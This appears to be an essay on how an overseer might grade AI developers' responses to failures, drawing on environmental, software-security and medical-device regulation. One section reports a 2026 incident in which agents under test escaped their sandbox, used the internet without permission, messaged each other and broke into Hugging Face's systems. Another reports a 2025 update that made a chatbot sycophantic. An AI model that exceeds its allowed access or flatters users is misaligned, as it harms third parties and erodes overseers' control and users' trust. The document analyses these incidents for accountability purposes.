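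Companies can drift into the same habit without a regulator. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a "capability trap". A team that has fallen behind can raise output immediately by skipping maintenance, training or documentation. But its methods and equipment deteriorate over the following months, so it falls behind again and has to skip even more. Managers see only that output rose when they applied pressure, and conclude that pressure works.

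Over time, such companies start to promote the people who rescue troubled projects. One project leader told the researchers, "Our culture rewards the heroes," and said that was how he had got where he was. The paper's title is a remark by an engineer at a car company.

Repenning and Sterman based their account on simulations and more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. They saw the pattern in almost every organisation they studied, but they didn't measure how much damage it did, and the pressure came from managers instead of outside graders. A response grade could still make the problem worse, because a team that gets a broken chatbot working again in three hours can show an overseer a timeline and a postmortem, while a team that finds the missing database field before release has almost nothing to show.

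The same research counts against harsh punishment. In every organisation studied, engineers routinely kept quiet about serious design problems because they feared retribution from managers. At one company their motto was "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution", and at another they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". As a result, the companies discovered problems late, when fixing them cost far more.

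The incentive to prevent failures also depends on what the overseer gives credit for. Repenning and Sterman observe that overtime spent reworking defective products helps only while it lasts, whereas removing the root cause of the defects permanently reduces the need for rework. Credit for fast patches would encourage developers to keep reacting to failures as they occur, while credit for removing root causes would encourage something much closer to prevention.

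Supporters of credit can reasonably reply that it should spare a developer the penalty for hiding a failure or delaying its repair, but not the cost of having failed. In the example, the overseer could split the $100,000 into $30,000 for the failure and $70,000 for concealment or delay. A developer that reports and repairs promptly would avoid the $70,000 but still pay the $30,000. This is Kaplow and Shavell's arithmetic with an explicit limit on the credit a developer can earn for good conduct after a failure.

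The overseer can also penalise poor prevention directly. In Guerrero and Innes's model, a firm that reports an accident may still pay a separate penalty for taking too little care. Under such a rule, an overseer could fine Alder for testing its update only on adult medicines, even if it handled the consequences well.

Neither charge accounts for what a developer earns by releasing early. If a month of extra sales is worth $100,000 to Birch, testing costs it $350,000 once those lost sales are included, which is more than the $300,000 it would expect to pay for ten failures without any leniency. An overseer could add Birch's gains from the early release to its fine. But any charge that a developer must still pay after confessing makes confessing less attractive, and American environmental regulators have run into this problem.

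### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in May 2000. The agency divides fines into two components. The "economic benefit" component takes back what a company gained by breaking the rule, such as the cost of equipment it should have bought. The "gravity" component is the punishment on top. Under the revised policy, EPA waives the whole gravity component if the company meets these conditions:

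- it found the violation through a systematic programme of checking itself
- it disclosed the violation within 21 days of finding it, before the government or a private plaintiff prompted it to
- it corrected the violation within 60 days
- it took steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperated with EPA
- the violation was not one of a repeated pattern, and neither caused nor threatened serious harm

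A company that found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions gets a 75% reduction, but it always owes the economic benefit component. The policy only guides EPA's officials, so a company can't enforce it. Since the conditions cover notification, correction and prevention of repeats, the policy is a fairly close real-world test of credit for repair.

EPA presented the policy as a success because about 670 organisations had used it by October 1999. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy, in 137 cases from 1994 to 1999, with the violations EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of those EPA found. Only about 290 disclosed violations were of any other kind, including illegal emissions, compared with nearly 14,000 from ordinary enforcement.

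The disclosed violations also seem to have been less serious. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 per violation, compared with $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases. In one early batch of 600 disclosed violations, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught, and found that companies tended to use it for failures to report required information. Large companies used it more than small ones.

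Pfaff and Sanchirico's most interesting explanation is the structure of the fine. Suppose a company faces a fine of $100,000 and a 30% chance of detection, so that silence costs $30,000 on average. If $98,000 of the fine is for gravity, which disclosure waives, the company pays only $2,000 when it discloses, so it discloses. If the fine is half gravity and half economic benefit, disclosure costs $50,000 and the company stays silent. In general, disclosure is cheaper than silence when the gravity share of the fine is larger than the chance of escaping detection.

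Companies save little money by failing to file a form, so fines for paperwork violations are probably almost all gravity, the part based on how serious the violation is. GTE's fine was 98% gravity, and EPA waived $2.38 million of it. Companies can save much more by not treating their waste water, and EPA still collects the part of a fine that recovers those savings. This rule stops companies from profiting from a violation, but it may also discourage them from disclosing the most profitable ones.

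The researchers knew how the fine was divided in only eight cases, too few to test this explanation. Their other explanations are that paperwork violations may be cheaper to find, that a company that admits to illegal emissions may face private lawsuits, and that some companies may disclose small violations to distract regulators from large ones. The policy also excluded violations involving serious harm, which would have kept out some of the worst cases.

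### What companies did after disclosing

Toffel and Short (2011) report more favourable results in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. They found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement away from them.

An earlier version of the research, by Toffel and Short (2008), examined facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. On average, facilities that joined the Audit Policy had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. The researchers found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean past records, but none among those with poor ones.

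Fewer inspections would reduce recorded violations even if nothing else had changed, just as hospitals that scan less record fewer clots. The fall in toxic releases is harder to explain that way if facilities recorded the releases whether or not an inspector came. Companies that were already improving may also have been the ones that chose to disclose. The difference between companies with clean records and those with poor ones fits that explanation, but it would also fit if self-policing works only at well-run companies.

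Pfaff and Sanchirico's findings are compatible with Toffel and Short's, because they measured what companies disclosed while Toffel and Short measured what companies did next. A company that reports an unlabelled drum of waste has disclosed a trivial problem, but it has also shown that someone there is checking the drums. Toffel and Short (2008) argue that disclosure can be a credible signal because a company has more to lose by admitting a violation to a regulator than by signing a code of conduct. Well-run companies may also have nothing worse to disclose. For an overseer of AI, voluntary reports would therefore help to identify developers that deserve less scrutiny, but they would do much less to uncover serious failures or reform careless developers.

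Neither piece of research tests whether leniency weakens prevention. Guerrero and Innes come closest, by comparing American states with different policies. Some states gave companies "privilege", which kept the findings of their self-audits out of court, usually on condition that they diligently corrected the violations. Others reduced the penalties for violations that companies reported, and some granted complete immunity. Guerrero and Innes tracked toxic emissions and government inspections for each industry in each state from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both pollution and inspections, while sweeping immunity increased both. Guerrero's *Essays in Regulatory Economics* (2011) reports the same contrast between privilege and sweeping immunity.

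This is consistent with the table of fines. A moderate discount encourages companies to look for violations and repair them, while eliminating the fine removes much of their reason to prevent them. The comparison controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but states chose their own laws, so a state that was becoming friendlier to industry might have granted sweeping immunity and also let pollution rise in other ways. The findings are still the best available evidence on the question, and they are a reason for caution about any safe harbour that would cancel penalties for AI developers altogether.

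Environmental regulators also had an advantage that most overseers of AI lack, because a company that kept quiet about a violation knew an inspector might find it. Ordinary enforcement uncovered more than 20,000 violations in the years that Pfaff and Sanchirico studied. *Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on Short's research, reports that watching companies works better than warning them at getting them to keep their promises to police themselves. An AI developer whose failures happen in private conversations or on its own servers has far less reason to expect an inspector. Until that changes, an overseer who offers credit for repair should expect developers to report mostly the failures they can admit with little harm to themselves.

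## Time to fix

A developer that wants credit for its repairs will probably cite their speed first. Speed is harder to grade than it looks because a developer can choose from several start and end points. "We fixed it in two hours" means little until the developer says which start and end points it used.

### The intervals inside "time to fix"

Suppose Alder's pharmacy chatbot gave its first wrong dose at ten on Monday morning, just after the faulty update went live. A pharmacist rang Alder's support line at ten on Tuesday. The rest of the response went as follows.

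| Interval | Alder's time | What a long interval suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to detection | 24 hours | Alder isn't looking for failures |
| Detection to containment | 2 hours | Nobody on duty has the means or authority to switch the feature off |
| Detection to notifying the parents | 7 hours | Alder can't identify the parents, or would rather not tell them |
| Detection to removing the cause | 6 days | The cause is hard to find or hard to remove |
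| Detection to the last pharmacy receiving the new version | 13 days | Pharmacies install updates slowly |

Alder can truthfully say that it dealt with the failure in two hours, although a parent whose pharmacy was the last to install the new version waited two weeks for the fix.

The intervals also differ in how much harm they allow. Parents could get a wrong dose only in the 26 hours between the first failure and containment, and children whose parents already had one remained in danger until the phone call. For the remaining days, the pharmacies went without a useful feature, but no more children were put at risk. A grader who cares about harm should therefore give most weight to the time from failure to containment and to notification, even though "fixed" usually suggests removing the cause.

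Companies already define these intervals differently. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study of 156 serious incidents at a large AI service, measures diagnosis from detection but mitigation from the onset of the failure. By that definition, Alder took 26 hours to mitigate its failure, while a company that counts from detection would report two hours for the same response.

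### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have been timing other companies' repairs for more than a decade. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit, and a patch is an update that removes it. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes, tests and releases a patch before anyone publishes the details. Traditionally, the vendor decided how long this should take.

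Google's researchers worked that way for over ten years and found the results disappointing. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws at all. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, therefore sets a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019) describes the procedure, which it last updated in July 2025:

- On day 0, the team sends the vendor a detailed private report.
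- Within about a week, it announces publicly that it has reported a flaw, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details.
- The vendor has until day 90 to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch.
- If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor has committed to releasing one within another 14 days.
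- If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90.

Publishing an unpatched flaw could help attackers. Project Zero replies that its reports usually cover only one of the several flaws an attack would need, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could find other flaws anyway. It also argues that attackers often discover the same flaws independently, so keeping them secret doesn't keep users safe. These are the team's judgements of its own policy, but few cases now test them, because by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws under deadline, and Google had extended the deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases.

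A high rate of compliance doesn't prove that deadlines make vendors faster, since the vendors might have sped up anyway. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) offers more direct evidence. It found that disclosure multiplied the "instantaneous probability" of a patch by nearly two and a half. That probability is the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment, if it hasn't already. If a vendor had a 1% chance of patching each flaw on any day, it would take 69 days to fix half of them. With a 2.5% chance, it would take about 27.

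Researchers do not pick at random which flaws to disclose, so some of that difference may come from the flaws themselves rather than from disclosure. The result also appeared in a second set of data, though, and Project Zero's experience is consistent with it. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. However, Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, so part of the gain may come at the expense of other flaws.

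### What the published fix times show

Project Zero has also published how long vendors took to fix the flaws it reported. Schoen (2022) gives averages for flaws reported between 2019 and 2021 that vendors had since fixed.

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Average days to fix | Fixed by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 | 90% |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 79% |
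| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 80% |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% |

The average time to fix across all vendors fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the team's choice of targets could affect the figures as much as any change by the vendors. Some of the gaps between vendors also reflect release schedules more than effort. Microsoft releases most of its security updates once a month, and Schoen suspects this is why it was slow and often needed the 14-day extension.

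For web browsers whose code is public, Schoen could split the total in two. The figures are average days.

| Browser | Report to patch | Patch to release | Report to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit (used in Apple's Safari) | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

An overseer would rank WebKit above Firefox if they measured the time until a patch appeared in the public code, but far below Firefox if they measured the time until users could install it. The first measure would also penalise Firefox for a sensible precaution, because its developers hold patches back so that attackers have less time to study them before users can update.

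Even "report to release" stops too early for many products. A chip company may send its patch to a phone maker, which has to build it into its own update before phone owners can install it. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and gives it as the main reason Project Zero began publishing early notices that July. A phone maker that sees a notice can ask the chip company about the flaw months before the details come out. Willis concedes that the notices will bring only unwelcome attention to vendors that have no phone makers or similar customers to alert.

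Hardly anyone measures the last step, when a fix reaches users' devices. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, which tracks the team's vulnerability reports, had a column for the date when the first user's device was known to be safe. On 3 November 2026, the page listed 57 closed reports from that year, with fix times from less than a day to 101 days. The entry in that column was "Unknown" for 46 of them.

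AI developers often have an advantage here, because a change to a model that runs on their own servers can reach every user within hours. But if they have released the model for others to download, or if customers choose when to move to a new version, there is again a delay before the fix reaches users. Alder's thirteen days came from pharmacies that installed updates once a fortnight.

### Deadlines for the people who install patches

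Project Zero times the companies that write patches, whereas the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) times the federal agencies that have to install them. In 2021 CISA began a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, and ordered agencies to patch each one by a set date. According to SecurityWeek, agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline.

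A directive from CISA (2026) revised those rules in June 2026, and agencies have until 7 December to adopt the new deadlines. The deadlines depend on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether success would give the attacker total or only partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations of these factors.

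| Other risks present | Attackers already exploit it | No known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Public, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
| Public, automatable | 3 days | 14 days |
| Public only | 14 days | 60 days |
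| Automatable only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Total control only | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| None | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It points out that three days is feasible only if a patch already exists, and that agencies may struggle to find out whether an attack can run automatically. The deadlines will still spread beyond government offices, because FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory from the same date.

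An overseer of AI could use the same principle without the same numbers. If a chatbot that anyone can use is already giving parents dangerous doses, and makes the same mistake for every children's medicine, its developer should have to fix it within hours. A clumsy phrase in a tool that six employees use can wait for the next release. A single deadline for all failures would be too loose for the chatbot or needlessly strict for the tool.

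### Why the clock works for software

Deadlines suit software vulnerabilities because an outsider determines when the deadline period starts. The date on Project Zero's report establishes when the vendor learnt of the flaw. Almost anyone with the right skills can check the fix by trying the original attack on the patched version. If the vendor misses the deadline, the researcher can penalise it by publishing the flaw, without a regulator or court.

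An AI developer often sets the date from which its time to fix is counted. If Birch's staff notice wrong doses in the chatbot's logs in March but don't tell the regulator until May, only Birch's records can show the two-month delay. A developer can therefore deliberately report a later date. People may also honestly disagree about the date, because an engineer may see something odd weeks before anyone recognises it as a failure.

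The end of the interval is also harder to verify. An attack on ordinary software usually either works or doesn't, whereas a language model may make a mistake only occasionally. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in one of every 200 answers. A tester who asks it 100 questions after the supposed repair has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes even if the developer has changed nothing. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 600 questions. Software patches can also be faulty, but testers can usually discover that sooner.

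These problems are smallest when an outside researcher finds the failure. The researcher could send the developer a dated report with a set of test questions, say publicly that the report exists, and repeat the test after 90 days. An overseer who wants to compare how fast developers fix failures should start with these cases. The times that developers report for failures they found themselves are still useful, but the overseer needs access to internal records to confirm them.

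### The slowest cases drop out of the average

An average time to fix can mislead even when everyone agrees on when to start and stop counting. Suppose Birch has ten failures. It fixes nine in one day each, and the tenth is still open after 200 days. If Birch averages only its closed cases, as is usual, its mean time to fix is one day. Counting the open case at its current age raises the mean to 20.9 days, which is still too low because that case hasn't been fixed yet.

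The usual method also makes Birch's record look worst just when Birch completes its hardest repair. If it closes the tenth case on day 201, its published mean rises from one day to 21. If it abandons the case, the mean stays at one day.

Schoen's averages leave out unfixed flaws, but the effect was small because only 11 of the 376 reported flaws remained unfixed. The effect is much larger for Google's Pixel phones, which had seven reports in 2026 on Project Zero's page of current cases. By 3 November, Google had closed two of them, after 85 and 95 days, while four of the other five had been open for between 188 and 231 days. The closed cases average 90 days, which alone would suggest that Google roughly meets its deadlines. The page lists overdue cases in a separate table, but anyone who averaged its "Fix time" column would miss them.

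A survival curve solves this. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. For repairs, it shows the share of failures still open after each number of days. A case that nobody has fixed counts as open up to its present age, and then leaves the calculation without counting as fixed. The Pixel reports work out like this:

- On day 38, the newest report leaves the calculation because it is only that old. Six remain.
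- On day 85, Google fixes one of the six, so the share still open is 5/6, or 83%.
- On day 95, Google fixes one of the remaining five. The share still open is 83% × 4/5, or 67%.
- Google fixes none of the other four, so the curve stays at 67% until day 231, where the data end.

The curve therefore estimates that two-thirds of Pixel reports stay open for more than seven months, far longer than an average of 90 days. Seven reports are far too few to grade Google on. The method also assumes that the newest report will progress like the older ones, which would be wrong if Google had just doubled its security staff. But it uses all the data on the page, including the cases an average would leave out. An overseer could ask each developer for the share of its failures still open after one day, 30 days and 90 days, plus the age of the oldest. Birch would have to report 10%, 10%, 10% and 200 days.

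Averages have another weakness, which survival curves reduce but don't remove. Most repairs are quick and a few are extremely slow, so the mean depends largely on how many slow ones happen to fall within the period. Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, tested this in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). He took incident records from several companies, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and shortened every incident in one group by 10%. Comparing the means often failed to show the improvement, and in many simulations the shortened group had the longer mean. He concluded that mean time to repair is a poor way to judge whether a company's response is improving.

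For example, suppose Birch has ten failures each quarter, and each has a 90% chance of taking one day to fix and a 10% chance of taking 200 days. Birch has a 35% chance of a quarter with no slow repairs and a mean of one day, a 39% chance of one slow repair and a mean of 20.9 days, and a 26% chance of more slow repairs and a higher mean. If Birch now makes every repair 10% faster, there is still a 34% chance that its mean will be higher next quarter than it was this quarter. The median, the time of the middle case, would vary much less, but it would stay at about one day even if the slow repairs took 400 days instead of 200.

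Luck mostly evens out over hundreds of similar failures. Serious AI incidents are too rare and too varied for that, so an overseer will learn more from the timeline of each one than from an average.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI as agents that could act on their own over many steps. They were supposed to have no internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

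| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until containment on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents using the internet without permission | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the test and advise that it doesn't need to stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected internal service offline | 15 |
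| 5–6 July | OpenAI makes a first repair | 14–15 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet and start exchanging messages again | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 7–9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | 4 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment | 0 |
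| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | |

OpenAI's time to containment was therefore one, 15, 23 or 55 days, depending on the start date used. The one-day figure accurately measures OpenAI's response to the alert of 19 July. It would be badly misleading as a grade for the whole response, because it leaves out every earlier opportunity to stop the agents.

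The count could start on 26 May, because somebody at OpenAI had by then seen the behaviour that later caused the harm. But the team saw an early and much milder form of it, and the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know what the team had seen. The fifty-five days counted from 26 May therefore mostly measure how badly information travelled inside the company. The 27 June alert is a fairer start for grading containment, because the responders had identified the test that was causing the activity and could have stopped it, but advised against doing so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents both dates as missed warnings. OpenAI agrees that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

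The choice of end point matters as much. If an overseer had measured only to the first repair, OpenAI's time to fix would have been about one day, counted from when it opened an incident on 5 July. But the agents were back on the internet two days after that repair, and the break-in at Hugging Face had not yet happened. An overseer should treat a repair as a provisional end point until the developer has shown that the harmful activity has ended. The final containment also has two possible dates. OpenAI's summary says that it began stopping test runs on 19 July, while the technical report dates "initial containment measures" to 20 July.

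OpenAI notified Hugging Face after Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself. According to The Record, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack by the time it announced it on 16 July, but did not know who was responsible. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials, learnt that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI told its victim on the day it understood what had happened, but this was nine days after the break-in began. That delay would have mattered a great deal to a victim that had not noticed the attack.

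Outside security specialists harshly criticized how OpenAI handled the period between the first repair and the second alert. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), said that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the internal service but didn't add monitoring to catch them if they did it again. He called this "nothing short of negligence". Williams had the benefit of hindsight, as any grader would, but OpenAI could have taken this precaution on 6 July with what it knew then. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had such monitoring at the time but was not running it on these tests.

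OpenAI has since adopted a much stricter time limit. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders' default was to continue when uncertain, and the test kept running. The new rule would have helped then only if the alert had counted as one of the most severe, so an overseer would also need to know how OpenAI ranks its alerts.

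The full report came out 37 days after containment, on the same day as an independent review. That delay seems reasonable for an investigation involving several companies. It would be a poor reason to mark OpenAI down, since publishing sooner would not have protected anyone OpenAI had already notified.

### Some failures are easier to undo

OpenAI responded much faster to a failure in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

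OpenAI fully reversed the April 2025 update about four days after its full release, compared with 23 days from the June alert to containment in the Hugging Face case. The 2025 failure was easier to fix, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI became worse at responding over the intervening year. In 2025 it had an earlier version of the model that it knew how to run, and every copy of the faulty one was on its own servers, so it could undo the failure before it fully understood the cause. Users also noticed the flattery at once and complained publicly. In 2026 the activity was inside a test that few people were watching, and restoring an earlier version would not have removed the agents from Hugging Face's systems.

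Ranganathan and colleagues found the same pattern in routine failures. Nearly all of their 156 incidents were errors, timeouts and crashes, not harmful answers. Engineers quickly ended 14 by restarting or rebalancing machines and seven by sending traffic elsewhere. Another 44 needed a change to code or settings, which took longest because engineers had to test the change first. In 75 cases, almost half, they took no action or only watched, often because the problem went away by itself. The slowest quarter of incidents took at least 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025 and at least 49 hours in May, and the researchers link the increase to repairs that people had to make by hand.

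A developer whose failures mostly clear up on their own will look faster than one whose failures need new code, even if its engineers are no better. An overseer can correct for some of this by comparing fix times only among similar failures. It could group failures into those that a developer can reverse by restoring an old version, those that need retraining, and those that have spread to other companies' systems.

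The correction shouldn't go too far, because how easily a developer can undo a failure depends partly on its own choices. A developer can keep the previous version ready to run, release updates to a few users first, and build a switch for each feature. Alder could turn off dosage answers in two hours because someone had built a switch for them. If Birch can only leave its whole chatbot running or shut it down, it is fair to mark Birch down for being slow.

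### When haste harms diagnosis

A developer under pressure to be quick may destroy the evidence it needs to find the cause of a failure. Restarting a server erases what was in its memory, and installing a new version can overwrite the faulty one. If Alder had reinstalled its chatbot on Tuesday without keeping a copy, the doses would have been right again by lunchtime, but its engineers might never have found the missing database field or the release process that let it through.

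CISA's guidance for the most urgent vulnerabilities is meant to allow for this. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, an agency should work out whether it has affected systems and assemble a team within two hours of CISA listing such a flaw. Over the rest of the first day it should save the data that would disappear if a computer lost power, collect the other evidence it needs, and only then apply the patch. Containment begins between hours 6 and 24, and CISA warns agencies not to destroy evidence prematurely or alert the intruder. Analysis follows on the second day and a written report on the third.

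That order suits an investigation into an intruder who may have been inside for weeks, but it would be wrong for a chatbot that is recommending dangerous doses to parents, because every hour spent gathering evidence puts more children at risk. Alder should switch the answers off first, and a good switch would leave the logs and the faulty version untouched. Where containment and evidence conflict, the overseer should accept slower containment only if the developer can show that nobody was in danger in the meantime.

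Haste can also end an investigation too soon. On 5 July OpenAI preserved the storage of the service that its agents had taken over, but it restarted the tests on 7 July, before the people in charge understood that the agents had been communicating or why that mattered. A longer pause would have given the team that had seen the messages in May more time to reach the people making the repair. It might still not have changed anything, since the agents used a different, previously unknown flaw the next time.

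An overseer can reduce the pressure by setting tight deadlines for containment and notification, and a looser deadline for diagnosis that applies only while the risky activity stays off. Alder's engineers could take until Friday to find the cause because on Tuesday the chatbot had stopped answering questions about doses.

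## Whether the root cause was found

If Alder had turned its chatbot's dosage answers back on without finding out why they had been wrong, children would soon have been at risk again. A grader therefore needs to judge whether a developer found the cause. This is hard because a developer can nearly always name a cause, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it is the right one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the most useful precedent because it has required medical device makers to look for causes systematically since 1997.

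### Corrective action in medical devices

The FDA calls its process corrective and preventive action, and until February 2026 its quality rules set out seven steps for it (21 CFR 820.100). Garcia's *Corrective and Preventive Action Subsystem*, a presentation by an FDA device specialist, goes through them. Alder doesn't make medical devices, but its wrong doses show what each step would involve.

| Step | What the manufacturer had to do | What Alder would do |
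|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse complaints, returned products, audits and other records for signs of a problem | Compare pharmacists' calls with its own logs |
| 2 | Investigate the cause | Trace the wrong doses to the missing database field |
| 3 | Choose actions that correct the problem and prevent it from recurring | Restore the field and require tests on children's medicines |
| 4 | Verify that the actions work and don't make the device worse | Check the children's doses, and check that the adult doses are still right |
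| 5 | Make the change and record it in its procedures | Add the new test to its written release process |
| 6 | Tell the people responsible for the product's quality | Brief the engineers who write release tests |
| 7 | Report to management | Tell its directors that the release process let the fault through |

In the first step, manufacturers had to use statistics where doing so would help detect recurring problems. When the FDA wrote the rule, it complained that it had "far too often" seen manufacturers misuse statistics to play down a problem.

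A preventive action removes the cause of a failure that hasn't happened yet. If Birch read Alder's postmortem and checked its own database for missing fields, that would be preventive action, although the same check at Alder would be part of a corrective action. The distinction comes from the Global Harmonization Task Force's *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), which device regulators and manufacturers wrote together. The guidance avoids the usual abbreviation, CAPA, because many people had wrongly concluded from it that every corrective action needs a preventive one.

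Not every failure needs an investigation. In one of the Task Force's examples, a research report names the supplier of a circuit board but leaves out the supplier's number. If this is a single oversight and anyone can still trace the supplier, the manufacturer can leave the report as it is. If several reports have the same gap and some suppliers are impossible to trace, the manufacturer should investigate why. The Task Force wants manufacturers to set thresholds for investigation in advance and to send any allegation of death or serious injury straight to investigation. An AI developer could do the same, and a grader could check whether it kept to its thresholds.

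The FDA's rules no longer include the seven steps. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) reports that a new regulation adopting ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers, took effect on 2 February 2026. The regulation's text, in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), has no section on corrective action because the standard already covers corrective and preventive action in separate clauses.

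Inspectors can also now read companies' internal audits, which the old rule kept confidential. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* that a lawyer at Johnson & Johnson said the company was being "more careful" about the language in its audits, so that they present the context accurately. That may make the audits more precise but also less frank. An overseer who demands to see an AI developer's internal investigations would run the same risk.

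### Better products or better paperwork

FDA inspectors find fault with device makers' corrective-action process more often than with any other part of their quality systems. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, a trade blog's tally of FDA data, counts 279 citations in fiscal year 2025 for inadequate corrective-action procedures, or 10.5% of all 2,660 device citations. Another 63 were for poor records of corrective action. The law firm Reed Smith's *FDA Inspections in 2025* gives about 2,330 device inspections for the year, so there were roughly 12 citations for inadequate procedures per 100 inspections. The true rate may be higher, because the FDA's data leave out forms that inspectors prepare by hand, according to its *Inspection Observations* page.

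Corrective action is even more prominent in warning letters, the FDA's formal notices of serious violations. The FDA cited it in 26 of 44 letters to device makers in the same fiscal year, according to *FDA Warning Letter Statistics on Medical Devices*. Corrective action failures were still among the most common quality violations in the last three months of 2025, according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026).

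Inspectors seem to cite corrective action less often, relative to other problems, under the new regulation. In just over 100 inspections up to the spring of 2026, they cited risk management most often, and they also cited outsourcing and complaint handling more often than corrective action. Manufacturers are unlikely to have improved so much within weeks. The FDA official who presented the figures said that risk is now central to the whole regulation, so inspectors are probably looking harder for failures in risk management and finding more of them.

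These figures show that many manufacturers don't follow the process properly, but not whether those that do make safer devices. To find out, researchers would have to compare injuries or recalls between manufacturers with good and bad corrective action, and account for careful manufacturers detecting more problems. These tallies don't include such a comparison. The number of citations is still high after almost three decades, perhaps because the process is hard to do well, or perhaps because manufacturers treat it as a form to fill in.

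Inspectors sometimes look beyond the forms. One manufacturer issued a software update to address faulty resistors. The FDA objected that the update could only detect resistor failures, not prevent them, according to a copy of the warning letter kept by Ofni Systems, a software vendor. An inspector who checked only that the company had recorded a cause and an action would have missed this. Garcia's list of inspectors' questions also includes whether the same problem recurs in later files, and whether the data a company uses to check its repair could reveal a recurrence.

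The Task Force tells managers not to judge the process by how many corrective actions staff have opened or closed, because those numbers don't show whether the actions worked. An AI overseer who gave credit for each completed investigation would make the same mistake.

### Why there is rarely one root cause

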